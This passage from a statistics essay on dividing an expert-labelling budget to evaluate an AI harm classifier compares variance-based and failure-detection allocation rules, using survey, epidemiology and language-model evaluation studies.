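This is easy to do with the posterior draws from the hierarchical model. The analyst discards every draw in which all the cells are within the limit, picks one of the remaining draws at random and labels the cell with the highest missed-harm rate in that draw. In the three-cell example, this procedure would choose laboratory questions about 98% of the time. The analyst first has to remove domains already known to fail, or nearly all the labels will go to them.

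### Searching for the worst subgroup

A related approach looks for the worst domain without setting a limit. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) does this with Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the highest or lowest value of a function using few measurements. It fits a statistical model to the subgroups measured so far, then measures the subgroup with the largest expected improvement, which here means how much worse the worst result is expected to become.

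Ha tested the method on two public datasets, one of census records and one of hourly bicycle rentals. The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with subgroups defined by age, race, gender and relationship. The bicycle subgroups were defined by season, weather, hour and working day. The prediction systems were simple regressions and gradient boosting, a method that combines many decision trees. Over 20 repetitions with each system, the search found the worst subgroup after about 100 subgroup measurements on the census data and 50 to 70 on the bicycle data. Random and exhaustive search took much longer.

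These figures count measurements, each of which used all the labels needed to evaluate a subgroup. With 29 labels per subgroup, 100 measurements would require 2,900 labels. The method also finds only the worst subgroup, which may be acceptable or may be one of several that are failing. In 2020, *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* had already described a way to find a classifier's weakest classes by choosing individual items to label instead of whole subgroups.

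More recent research on language models looks for failures that may not match any predefined cell. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) try to find error slices, which are groups of similar inputs on which a model often makes mistakes. An annotator judges whether a chosen example belongs to a slice, and a small classifier learns to recognise the slice's other members. The researchers tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal representations of the language model Llama 3.1.

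Choosing the examples the classifier was least certain about worked better than choosing at random. For one slice, comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. But results varied between slices and methods. In one comparison, a few hundred labels were enough for slices about women or Christians, while some slices defined by readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000. The annotators were identifying slices that people had already defined, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find an unknown failure.

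*ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for several kinds of failure at once within a fixed budget of test prompts. It groups similar failures into failure modes and adds each failure found to a score, up to a maximum per mode. Once a mode reaches its maximum, only failures in other modes raise the score. This avoids the weakness of always testing where failure is most likely. Such a search can suggest new cells for the hierarchical model, but because it targets failures, the share of failures among its prompts does not estimate the harm rate in ordinary traffic.

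Targeted searches are most useful when problems are concentrated. Lee proves this for human comparisons of two models. If the models' differences are spread evenly over many types of prompt, no allocation is much better than sampling in proportion to traffic. If a few types contain most of the difference, it helps to screen all types first and then concentrate on the most promising 10% to 30%. With 50 types, the recommended screening takes at least 39 judgments per type, or nearly 2,000 in total. An analyst with a smaller budget has to rely more on the pooled model to decide which domains to check first.

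## Why the two rules pick different cells

In the three-cell example, the variance rule and the detection rule rank the cells in opposite orders. The table shows the value of a batch of 20 labels in each cell, because a single label has no value for detection in two of the cells. As before, the loss is 10 for missing a failing domain and 2 for restricting a sound one.

| Cell | Share of passed outputs | Reduction in overall variance | Variance rank | Reduction in expected loss | Detection rank |
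|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everyday chat | 80% | 6.8% | 1 | almost 0 | 3 |
| B, medical advice | 18% | 4.6% | 2 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| C, laboratory questions | 2% | 1.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 1 |

Under the variance rule, the best cell is worth about six times as much as the worst. Under the detection rule, laboratory questions are worth several thousand times as much as medical advice. The difference in traffic shares is enough to put laboratory questions last under the variance rule, but the rules can also disagree about cells of the same size.

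### Squared traffic shares

The overall variance weights each cell by the square of its share, so chat accounts for 75% of that variance, medical advice for 23% and laboratory questions for 2%.

Even perfect knowledge of laboratory questions would therefore remove only 2% of the overall variance, lowering the standard deviation from 0.649 to 0.642 percentage points. Six more chat labels would achieve the same reduction on average.

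The detection rule ignores traffic shares if a failure is equally bad in every domain. An analyst might instead weight failures by the number of people they reach, multiplying both losses by each cell's traffic share. Laboratory questions would still come first, with a value of about 0.015 for 20 labels, against less than 0.0001 for medical advice. Ignoring traffic shares therefore doesn't explain why laboratory questions rank so high under the detection rule.

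Epidemiologists face a similar choice of weights when they divide antibody tests among groups. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and epidemiological parameters with uncertainty from serological surveys* recommends more tests for groups with higher prevalence and groups with more influence on the quantity being estimated. The best allocation therefore changes with that quantity, even when the data stay the same.

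### An average and a tail

The overall harm rate is an average, while detecting a cell above the limit depends on the upper tail of that cell's posterior. A cell's harm rate can be uncertain and still be safely below the limit. Medical advice has a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points, but the 10% limit is more than four standard deviations above its mean. More labels there would improve the estimate of the average without changing any decision.

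A label can also lower the expected loss when it does little to reduce the overall variance. Suppose a fourth cell, financial advice, has the posterior Beta(34, 366) and the same traffic share as medical advice. Its mean is 8.5% and its standard deviation is 1.39 points. The chance that it is over the limit is 14%, about the same as for laboratory questions. One financial label would reduce the overall variance about an eighth as much as one medical label would, but it would lower the expected loss by 0.014, while the medical label would not lower it.

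The contrast is even clearer if the analyst counts failing cells instead of averaging their rates. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar count, the number of prompts on which a system's success rate is above a threshold. If the cells are independent, the variance of the count is the sum of q(1 − q), where q is each cell's chance of being over the limit. Laboratory questions contribute 98% of the variance of the number of failing cells, but 2% of the variance of the overall rate.

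One of their tests shows that a high average refusal rate can hide a prompt the model almost never refuses. They gave GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts from the benchmark JailbreakBench many times each. It refused 95 of them on more than 95% of attempts, so its average refusal rate was above 90%. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one harmful prompt less than 2% of the time.

A search for failures can also leave the rest of the traffic poorly measured. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) simulated investigating claims in 50 groups with different fraud rates. It used Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible rate for each group and investigates a claim from the group with the highest draw. The estimates of the high fraud rates soon became accurate, but those of the low rates were still poor after 1,000 investigations because the method rarely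 sampled those groups. Estimating an overall rate requires good estimates for the low-risk groups too, especially if they contain most of the traffic.

### Specificity errors and hidden failures

The three-cell example measures missed harm directly, from expert labels on passed outputs. An analyst can instead infer a cell's harm rate from its flag rate, using pooled estimates of sensitivity and specificity in the Rogan–Gladen correction. Errors in these two accuracies then have very different effects. For small errors,

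error in harm rate ≈ [(1 − h) × error in specificity − h × error in sensitivity] / J

where h is the harm rate and J is Youden's index. Take the judge with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, and a harm rate of 2%. Overestimating specificity by 1 percentage point raises the estimated harm rate by about 1.3 points. Overestimating sensitivity by 1 point lowers it by less than 0.03 points.

Variances depend on the squares of these weights, and the ratio of 0.98² to 0.02² is about 2,400 to 1. *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys* uses the same squared weights to plan how many people with and without depression a validation study should include.

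The ratio of 2,400 assumes that the two accuracies are equally uncertain. Sensitivity is usually more uncertain, which lowers the ratio. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels, specificity would contribute about 900 times as much variance as sensitivity for this judge. If experts labeled only 18 harmful outputs, they would need to label about 16,000 harmless ones before the two contributions were equal.

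The best split found earlier has about 30 harmless items for every harmful one, so only about six of 200 calibration labels would go to harmful items. The estimate of sensitivity would then have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

That imprecision is a serious problem for detection because low sensitivity can hide a failure. As before, this judge flags 7.3% of outputs when 2% are harmful. But if its sensitivity on laboratory questions were only 19%, with the same specificity, that flag rate would mean a harm rate of 11.6% and a missed-harm rate of just over 10%. The domain would be failing, but it would have the same flag rate as a sound one. The approximation above does not cover this case because the error in sensitivity is more than 60 points.

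In a medical simulation, flagged cases provided little information about missed ones. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* simulated two screening tests on 20,000 people, 1% of whom had a disease. Nobody checked the people who were negative on both tests. In one simulation, the first test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. With prior information about specificity alone, the 95% interval was 94.0% to 95.2% for specificity and 3% to 96% for sensitivity. Adding prior information about sensitivity narrowed the sensitivity interval to 85–95%, but that precision came largely from the prior.

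Measuring specificity with too few labels can shift an estimate as well as widen its interval. In further experiments with simulated antibody tests, *When Bayes goes bad* found that a smaller sample lowered the estimated prevalence when specificity was close to 1 and raised it when specificity was lower. This is another reason to measure specificity well if the goal is to estimate the overall rate.

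The strong asymmetry holds only if harm is rare and the analyst infers the harm rate from flags. At a harm rate of 10%, the ratio of squared weights falls to 81 to 1, and at 50% the weights are equal. The asymmetry also disappears if experts label random samples of the flagged and passed outputs, because the analyst then doesn't need the correction. For the same judge and a harm rate of 2%, Neyman's rule would give about 65% of those labels to passed outputs, which is where missed harm is found. Direct sampling therefore brings the two aims closer together.

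### Pooling and the unusual cell

Pooling can make a cell look well understood before an expert has read anything in it. Suppose the other cells are very similar, and the model gives an unlabelled laboratory cell the posterior Beta(2, 78), the same as for medical advice. The table shows how this changes the value of 20 laboratory labels.

| Posterior for laboratory questions | Reduction in overall variance (10⁻⁷) | Reduction in expected loss |
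|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19) | 4.5 | 0.74 |
| Beta(2, 78) | 0.24 | 0.0002 |

The cell loses priority under both rules. Its value falls by a factor of about 19 under the variance rule and several thousand under the detection rule. The drop is larger under the detection rule because the chance of a rate above 10% falls much faster than the variance.

The consequences also differ if the model is wrong. If the true missed-harm rate for laboratory questions were 20% instead of 2.5%, the estimated overall rate would be off by 0.35 percentage points, about half of its current standard deviation. But the developer would leave a failing domain alone, and the detection rule would give no reason to check it.

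Labels could correct this mistake, but slowly. If the true rate is 20%, experts would need to label about 35 passed outputs, and find seven harmful, before the chance of failure was high enough for the developer to restrict the domain. Under Beta(1, 19), one harmful label would be enough. The over-pooling checks described earlier therefore matter most when the aim is to find failures.

The same caution applies to a judge's accuracy when several models share one estimate of it. Fiedler recommends that analysts justify any shared calibration instead of using it by default. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one look better. A small bias can also move a domain that is close to its limit to the other side.

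### When the rules agree

In the example, the two rules disagree mainly because the cells have very different shares of traffic. If each cell had a third of the passed outputs, the variance rule would give its first 90 labels to laboratory questions. Even if laboratory questions made up only 4% of passed outputs instead of 2%, and chat 78%, the variance rule would give laboratory questions the first two labels before moving to chat. But the two rules can still disagree when shares are equal, as the comparison of medical and financial advice shows.

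The rules can also agree when one large cell is close to the limit. Suppose chat had the posterior Beta(16, 184), with a mean of 8% and a 15% chance of being over the limit. One chat label would reduce the overall variance nearly ten times as much as one medical label, and would lower the expected loss by about 0.04. The detection rule would still put laboratory questions first, because a label there would lower the expected loss by 0.135. It would switch to chat if experts had already settled the laboratory cell, or if the analyst weighted the costs by traffic, because a failure in chat would reach 40 times as many outputs.

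Correlation between cells can also make the two rules agree. As calculated earlier, the variance rule puts laboratory questions first once their correlation with chat exceeds about 0.16. If the two cells are in fact unrelated, a laboratory label still helps detect a failure there, but it improves the estimate of the overall rate much less than the rule predicts.

### How the goal changes the value of targeting

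The clearest experiment on the role of the goal used classifiers instead of AI judges. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. Their cells were the classes that a classifier predicted, so one cell might contain every image it had called a lizard. They compared three methods over 1,000 runs:

- random labelling with a uniform prior
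- random labelling with an informative prior, which used the classifier's average confidence in each class and counted as two labels
- active labelling by Thompson sampling, with the same informative prior

When the goal was to estimate the accuracy of every class, informative priors reduced the error much more than active labelling did. With 5,000 labels on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, informative priors cut the error from 18.8 percentage points (with uniform priors) to 12.1, and adding active labelling cut it to 11.6. Active labelling had a lower error than informative priors alone in 11 of 15 settings.

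Most, but not all, of those gains were small. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, active labelling removed about a third of the error that remained with informative priors. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, it removed between a quarter and a half.

Another goal was to find the least accurate class. The table gives the share of the test set that the researchers had to label to identify that class reliably. Both methods used informative priors.

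| Dataset | Classes | Random labelling | Active labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| SVHN | 10 | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 7.6% | 11.6% |

On ImageNet, active labelling found the worst class with about 4,650 labels, while random labelling needed more than 47,000. With a similar number of labels, active labelling had barely improved the estimates of all the classes. This makes sense because estimating every class requires labels in each one, whereas a search for the worst class can drop most classes after a few good results.

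DBpedia was an exception, since active labelling needed about 50% more labels than random labelling. The worst class there may have been so much less accurate than the others that random labelling found it quickly. To find the three worst classes on DBpedia, active labelling needed 57% of the labels, while random labelling needed 90%. On SVHN, active labelling helped only a little, probably because the classes had similar accuracies and were hard to rank.

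Ji and colleagues also searched for the class with the most serious mistakes. In one test on CIFAR-100, they treated misclassifying a person as ten times as serious as any other error. Active labelling needed about 2,200 labels to find the worst class, compared with 9,100 for random labelling. Targeting can therefore save labels when some failures are much more serious than others, as they are among harm categories.

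Neither of their main goals is quite the same as the two rules compared here. For estimation, they minimised the sum of each class's share × variance, whereas the variance rule minimises the sum of share² × variance. The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking in the three-cell example:

| Cell | Value of one label, share² × variance (10⁻⁷) | Value of one label, share × variance (10⁻⁷) |
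|---|---|---|
| A, everyday chat | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| B, medical advice | 1.20 | 6.7 |
| C, laboratory questions | 0.43 | 21.5 |

Under their estimation goal, experts would therefore label laboratory questions first, because the aim is a good estimate for every cell and not only a good average. Their search for the least accurate class also differs from the detection rule, since that class may still be acceptable. They treated the classes as independent, so their experiment does not test the effects of pooling.

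### Later tests on language models

Later researchers have tested targeted labelling on language models, but usually for one goal at a time. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026) adapted the estimation method of Ji and colleagues to estimate GPT-4o mini's accuracy on exam questions in five subjects, with 20, 60 or 80 labels per subject. The adapted method had a lower error than random sampling in 10 of the 15 cases.

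The gains again varied by subject. In physics, with 20 labels, the error fell from 12.6 to 9.1 percentage points, but in mathematics random sampling was better at every budget. The adapted method was also somewhat biased because it started from a prior with a mean of 50%. In physics, its estimates varied less than those from random sampling, but at 35 labels they were still biased enough to fail the researchers' own accuracy test.

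Two other studies also focus on overall performance. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the computation needed to choose which outputs to label while keeping estimation error low. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate text. Its method gave better estimates than uniform sampling on several benchmarks and came close to the performance of Neyman allocation with the true variances.

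The threshold counts from Kher and colleagues are closer to the detection rule. Their method gives the next attempt to the prompt expected to most reduce the variance of the count. They compared it with giving every prompt the same number of attempts, at thresholds from 50% to 95%. The targeted method matched the accuracy that equal allocation reached with its full budget, using 40% to 67% fewer attempts on GAIA, a set of web-search questions, and 20% to 53% fewer on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

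On JailbreakBench, targeting saved nothing at a threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly all the prompts almost every time, and confirming such a high refusal rate takes many attempts per prompt. At thresholds of 80% or lower, a few attempts settled most prompts, and targeting saved between 54% and 84%. The savings therefore depend on the threshold, even with the same prompts and model.

The targeted method's measured advantage also depends on what its estimates are compared with. Kher and colleagues checked how quickly each method approached the posterior from all their data. With an average of 10 attempts per prompt on GAIA, the error under equal allocation was 3.4 times the error under the targeted method. The ratio was only 1.1 when they compared the estimates with a simple count of observed success rates above the threshold. They attribute the difference to noise in that count, which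 came from only 20 attempts per prompt.

A more direct search for failures produced the largest gains. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used 824 recorded attempts by a GPT-4o agent at 70 airline tasks. The paper scored the impact of a failure from 1, for looking up information, to 5, for an action the agent could not reverse. Its method predicted each task's failure rate from the task's features and earlier results, then used Thompson sampling weighted by impact.

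With 50 attempts, the method found 86% of the impact that a perfect choice of attempts would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. It used less than 3% of the attempts on tasks that never failed, while equal allocation used 34%. Predictions from task features helped only for about the first 100 attempts. After that, each task's own results were informative enough, as should happen with partial pooling.

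These figures probably overstate the benefit for detection. The score counts every failed attempt, so the method can raise its score by repeating a task already found to be unreliable. The version of the detection rule that keeps labelling the cell most likely to fail behaves similarly. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. They also warn that a task with few attempts is unexamined, not verified as safe, and note that spreading attempts over more tasks can be better for estimating average accuracy.

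Targeting had a smaller effect where the groups were more alike. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) estimated how often different groups of people would call a response sarcastic, using a language model and 200 human labels. Half of the labels were sampled uniformly as a pilot, and an adaptive rule allocated the rest. For Black evaluators, whose ratings the model predicted worst, the adaptive method's error was 8.2, compared with 8.7 for prediction-powered inference. The model's error rates were nearly the same across the other ethnic groups, and the rule gave each of them between 13% fewer and 8% more labels than uniform sampling would have.

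None of these experiments compares the two goals on the same expert labels of harm. Shen and colleagues, who correct for judge errors that differ between subgroups, list the allocation of labels to subgroups as future work. They propose allocating labels to reduce variance or mean squared error, so testing the detection rule would require a separate study.

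## Dividing one label budget between the two aims

Most developers want a precise estimate of the overall harm rate and some assurance that no domain is failing, and the same experts must supply the labels for both. Suppose the experts in the three-cell example can label 60 more passed outputs. The variance rule would give about 51 to everyday chat (cell A), 9 to medical advice (cell B) and none to laboratory questions (cell C). On average, this would lower the standard deviation of the overall missed-harm rate from 0.65 to 0.59 percentage points. The chance that laboratory questions exceed the 10% limit would stay at 13.5%.

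### A minimum number of labels per cell

The simplest compromise is a floor:

labels in cell c ≥ m, for every cell c

The analyst first brings every cell up to m labels, then allocates the remaining labels by the variance rule. For a limit of 10%, the detection arithmetic suggests m = 29.

Chat and medical advice already have more labels than that, so only laboratory questions fall short. If the analyst reserves 29 new labels for them and divides the other 31 by the variance rule, 30 go to chat and one to medical advice. The standard deviation of the overall rate then falls to 0.61 points instead of 0.59. The variance rule alone would reach the same precision with about 36 labels, so the floor reduces the precision of the overall estimate by as much as losing 24 of the 60 labels would.

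In return, the developer learns a lot about laboratory questions. Under the model, there is a 40% chance that all 29 labels are harmless, which would lower the chance of a rate above 10% from 13.5% to 0.6%. Any harmful output would reveal a possible failure. The chance of a rate above 10% would be 4% after one harmful output, 13% after two and 28% after three. The last figure is high enough for the developer to restrict the domain under the costs used earlier. There is a 21% chance of finding three or more.

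A floor needs no statistical model, so it still works if the pooled prior makes laboratory questions look safer than they are. However, it assigns as many labels to a cell that is almost certainly sound as to a doubtful one, and it provides no rule for what to do after an ambiguous result.

Statistics Canada used floors when it redesigned its monthly Labour Force Survey in the 1990s. The survey had to measure unemployment for the whole country, each province and dozens of small regions. *Sample Allocation for the Canadian Labour Force* (Mian and Laniel, 1994) describes how the agency kept the budget in two parts. A core sample of 42,310 households served mainly the national and provincial estimates. Another government department paid for 16,540 more, which the agency could use only to improve the estimates for unemployment insurance regions. Each economic region had to have at least 200 core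 households (300 in Alberta), and each insurance region at least 600 households in total.

The floors let the agency favour the large regions without neglecting the small ones. Ontario's core sample stayed at 8,517 households, but the largest regional sample grew from 1,891 to 3,379. One small region dropped from 585 to 236, and the relative error of its unemployment estimate (the standard error divided by the estimate) rose from 13.1% to 20.7%. That was still within the 25% the agency allowed for such regions. Ontario's own relative error fell from 4.1% to 3.7%.

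### A cap on each cell's chance of failing

The analyst can instead set a target for what the labels should show:

probability that the rate in cell c is above the limit ≤ cap, for every cell c

Experts label any cell above the cap until it meets the target or the developer decides to treat it as failing. The variance rule then allocates the remaining labels. With a cap of 5%, laboratory questions would need ten harmless labels in a row. They would need 27 labels in total if one were harmful, and 42 if two were. Medical advice is already at 0.24%, so it would need none.

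A cap therefore uses labels only where there is doubt, but a cell near the limit can use up the whole budget. For example, legal advice, from the earlier five-cell comparison, has a 48% chance that its rate is over 10%. If its true rate were 9%, bringing that chance down to 5% would typically take about 2,600 more labels. The analyst therefore needs a maximum number of labels per cell as well as a cap.

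The cap also depends on the model, because an over-pooled cell could meet it before an expert had read anything there.

*More with Less* (Tam, 2026) shows both the appeal of caps and this danger. Tam simulated a labour-force survey of a million people in ten regions, and capped the relative error at 3% nationally and 8% in every region. Neyman allocation for the unemployment rate used 68,697 people and met the national cap, but the relative error in the worst region was 13.5%. An algorithm that finds the smallest sample satisfying every cap needed 91,308 people, a third more. A hierarchical model met the same caps with 18,262 people.

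But in one sample, the model's estimate for an unusual region was badly wrong even though the region met its cap. Tam gives the error as 43%, although the reported estimate of 1.4% and true rate of 1.8% imply about 22%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the model's 95% intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, but the simulated regions mostly followed the model's assumptions. Tam accepts a smaller sample only if the estimates are also close to the true values. A real survey would use earlier direct estimates in place of the true values. An analyst can similarly require a few labels in every cell before trusting the cap.

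It is also possible to cap the cell errors and the overall error together. Kartik, Sood and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Distributions*, did this for coronavirus antibody tests in Los Angeles County. Their main algorithm minimises the error of the worst-measured group, which can give a tiny group a very large share of the tests. An extension adds the overall infection rate:

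p(1 − p) / n ≤ the group's limit, for every group

sum of w² p(1 − p) / n ≤ the overall limit

Here p is a group's infection rate, w its share of the population and n its number of tests. For each batch, the method replaces p(1 − p) with a cautious upper bound, then looks for the allocation that minimizes the largest ratio of an error to its limit. Pacific Islanders, about 0.3% of the population, got fewer tests than under the main algorithm but many more than their population share alone would give them. Kartik and colleagues prove a guarantee only for the main algorithm. The extension is a heuristic, though in their example its allocation came close to the one they would have chosen knowing the true rates.

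In the three-cell example, 15 labels on laboratory questions and 45 on the other cells would bring every cell's standard deviation below 3.6 points and the overall standard deviation just below 0.60. But these limits control precision and don't account for how far a cell is from failing.

### A weighted sum of the two gains

A third method gives every possible batch of labels a single score. The two gains have different units, so the analyst has to make them comparable. One way is to divide each by its current total:

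score = reduction in overall variance / current variance + g × reduction in expected loss / current expected loss

The weight g represents how much detection matters. For the 20-label batches compared earlier, the variance term is 5.7 percentage points higher for chat than for laboratory questions, while the loss term is 54% for laboratory questions and almost zero for the other types. Laboratory questions should therefore be labeled first when g is above about 0.11.

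Without the division, the result would depend on arbitrary units, because expressing harm rates in percentage points instead of proportions multiplies every variance by 10,000 but leaves the losses unchanged. If the analyst recalculates the denominators after every batch, a trivial improvement will look like a large percentage once experts have settled the laboratory questions, because the remaining expected loss is tiny. Keeping the starting totals in the denominators avoids this.

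Most people couldn't say what g should be, but they can choose between two concrete plans. The variance rule's allocation gives a final standard deviation of 0.59 points and no new evidence on laboratory questions. The other plan gives a slightly higher standard deviation, 0.61 points, but includes 29 laboratory labels. Anyone who prefers the second plan is implicitly setting g above about 0.10.

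A weighted sum can also neglect a cell completely, because a gain elsewhere can always make up for it. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, studied this with the 26 cantons of Switzerland, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. In the notation used here, they minimise

sum of (w^q × cell variance) + G × (sum of w^q) × overall variance

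The exponent q, between 0 and 2, determines how much more large cantons count than small ones. G is the priority of the national estimate, and the sum of w^q beside it puts the two parts on a comparable scale. As in a hierarchical model, each canton's estimate uses information from the others.

With 10,000 respondents and no weight on the national estimate, the worst canton's relative error was 6.6% when q was 0.5 and 15.6% when q was 2. Their formula gives an error of 15.6% for a canton with one respondent, the minimum they allowed. Borrowing contributes to this, because it can give a canton with almost no data a tolerable calculated error. They also tried capping every canton's error at 8%, which required at least 113 respondents in each. The cap made the weighted sum worse by about 4% at q = 2 and by at most 1.4% at lower values, so adding a floor or cap to a weighted sum does little harm.

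### Power allocation

Power allocation, which Bankier proposed in 1988 for surveys that need both national and regional estimates, uses only the size of each cell:

labels in cell c = total labels × w_c^p / sum of w^p over all cells

An exponent p of 1 gives proportional sampling, and an exponent of 0 gives every cell the same number of labels. With p = ½, the square-root rule, a cell with 40 times the traffic gets only about six times as many labels. This rule splits the 60 labels into 37 for chat, 17 for medical advice and 6 for laboratory questions.

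This simple rule can come close to the best allocation. Molefe and Clark compared the two for 15 combinations of q and G, and power allocation with a well-chosen exponent was never more than 3.4% worse on their weighted sum. The best exponent was close to q/2 when only the cantons mattered, and moved towards 1 as the national estimate became more important. Similarly, the Canadian studies found that, within provinces, proportional allocation was better for the provincial and national estimates, while the square-root rule was slightly better for the smaller regions.

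Power allocation does not account for how uncertain each cell is, though, so it would give a well-understood cell and an unexamined one the same number of labels if their traffic were equal. The analyst can partly correct this by applying the formula to the total evidence in each cell instead of the new labels alone. If the analyst treats the posterior counts as labels, the square-root rule would split the 60 new labels into about 20, 25 and 15.

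### The 60 labels compared

The table shows the average result of each allocation. The expected loss starts at about 1.37, nearly all of it from laboratory questions. The last column gives the chance that laboratory questions are over the limit if all their new labels are harmless.

| Method | Labels to A, B, C | Standard deviation of overall rate | Reduction in expected loss | C over 10% if all its labels are harmless |
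|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance rule | 51, 9, 0 | 0.590 | almost 0 | 13.5% |
| Proportional (p = 1) | 48, 11, 1 | 0.590 | 0.14 | 12.2% |
| Square root (p = ½) | 37, 17, 6 | 0.594 | 0.49 | 7.2% |
| Cap of 5%, stopping at 10 labels in C | 44, 6, 10 | 0.596 | 0.56 | 4.7% |
| Equal numbers (p = 0) | 20, 20, 20 | 0.608 | 0.74 | 1.6% |
| Floor of 29 new labels in C | 30, 1, 29 | 0.612 | 0.82 | 0.6% |

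The standard deviation hardly changes from one row to the next, but the benefit for detection changes a great deal. The first few laboratory labels offer the best trade-off. Six of them achieve 60% of the floor's reduction in expected loss and add less than 0.005 points to the standard deviation of the overall estimate.

### When the compromise becomes expensive

The floor takes few labels in this example because only one cell needs it. If the same 2% of traffic consisted of 20 small cells, each with the posterior Beta(1, 19), a floor of 29 labels per cell would use 580 of a 600-label budget. The standard deviation of the overall rate would be 0.62 points, compared with 0.36 under the variance rule. There would also be more false alarms, since about five of the 20 cells would produce at least one harmful label even if every cell had a missed-harm rate of 1%.

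The floor also reduces precision more when the pilot is small. Chat and medical advice already have 280 counts of evidence between them, so 29 labels more or fewer make little difference. With a tenth of that evidence and the same estimated rates, the floor would leave the standard deviation at 1.36 points instead of 1.11. A strict limit also increases the loss of precision because it requires a higher floor. A limit of 1% requires 299 labels, five times the whole budget.

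The most direct remedy for having too many cells is to merge some. Statistics Canada combined pairs of neighbouring, thinly populated regions in four provinces because sampling enough people in each region would have cost too much and burdened the residents. Here, merging would mean setting the floor for a whole prompt domain instead of for each harm category within it. But merging can hide a failure. If one of five equally large cells in a domain has a missed-harm rate of 20% and the other four have a rate of zero, the domain's rate is 4%, well within the limit.

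### What disease surveys found

Researchers who map infectious diseases choose between similar rules when they decide which villages or households to test next. In *Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys*, Chipeta, Terlouw and colleagues (2015) tested a rule that picks the sites with the largest prediction variance. They simulated 4,096 possible sites, with correlated values at nearby sites, and sampled 100. When they started with 30 sites and added one at a time, the average prediction variance fell to 0.24, compared with 0.33 when they chose all the sites in advance.

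They wanted an accurate map of the whole area, so they gave every location equal weight. They point out that a different aim needs a different criterion, and that a survey to find places above a threshold should gradually concentrate on areas of high prevalence. Their later software package, *geosample* (Chipeta, Rowlingson and Diggle, 2019), lets users sample either where the prediction variance is largest or where the probability of exceeding the threshold is closest to 50%.

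In *Adaptive geostatistical sampling enables efficient identification of malaria hotspots*, Kabaghe, Chipeta and colleagues (2017) used the method in the field in Malawi. They chose households mainly where the predictions were most uncertain. Over five rounds in 12 months, they tested 876 young children and mapped several hotspots where predicted malaria prevalence was above 30%. The study shows that repeated adaptive sampling is practical, but it doesn't measure how much the method helps because it had no comparison group of randomly chosen households.

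Andrade-Pacheco, Rerolle and colleagues (2020) measure the trade-off most clearly in *Finding hotspots*. They simulated two parasitic diseases in four countries, based on real surveys, with thresholds of 10% or 2%. Starting from 100 random villages, they added up to 100 more, chosen either at random or where the probability of exceeding the threshold was closest to 50%. When they chose one village at a time, the targeted method needed 7 to 36 new villages to classify the rest as accurately as 100 random ones.

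When both methods added the full 100 villages, the targeted method classified more accurately in every country, by 2 to 4%. But its prevalence estimates had a larger mean squared error in three of the four countries. Andrade-Pacheco and colleagues conclude that optimising for one goal worsens performance on others, and they recommend prediction variance when the aim is to estimate prevalence precisely.

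Accuracy can also be a poor measure of detection. In Haiti, labelling 31 targeted villages gave the same accuracy as labelling 100 random ones, but the map from the targeted villages identified only 35% of the hotspots, compared with 43% for the random ones. The targeting rule favoured sites whose status was most uncertain, which is a weaker rule for detection than minimising expected loss. An analyst who cares mainly about missed failures should compare methods on the share of failures found.

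### Choosing a method

How to divide the labels depends mainly on the decision the estimate will serve. If a developer only wants to publish an overall harm rate or compare two versions of a model, the variance rule or proportional sampling is enough, perhaps with a few labels in each small cell as a precaution. If the developer will approve or restrict each domain separately, a cap on the chance of failure fits the decision more closely. A floor suits a developer who needs both and doesn't yet trust the pooled model, as is usual after a small pilot.

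The number of labels to reserve depends on how bad it is to miss a failure. In the example, missing a failure is five times as bad as restricting a sound domain, and 29 laboratory labels lower the expected loss by 0.82. If the two mistakes were equally bad, with a loss of 2 each, the same labels would lower it by only 0.08. Where a single harmful answer could do serious damage, the developer should also set a stricter limit for that domain, which requires more labels.

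The number of cells determines whether the budget can cover a floor in each one. The analyst can check this before any labelling by adding up the labels that each cell still needs. The Canadian survey set aside 28% of its households for regional estimates, and the minimum of 113 respondents per canton accounted for 29% of the Swiss sample. Both surveys left most of their sample for other purposes, though neither figure is an optimum. If the floors would take much more than half of the budget, the square-root rule is a better starting point. The analyst can then use the detection rule to pick a few cells for a full batch of labels, and record the remaining small cells as unexamined.

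## Running the label batches, stopping and reporting

Experts usually work through a label budget in several rounds, and the results of each round determine where the next labels go. This saves labels, but luck in an early round then affects what experts read later, which biases some common estimates.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the rules.** Before any labels arrive, the developer sets the limit for each domain and the cost of each kind of mistake. The analyst writes down the allocation rule and the stopping rule.
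2. **Run the pilot.** The analyst draws outputs at random from the flagged and the passed outputs of every cell, and experts label them.
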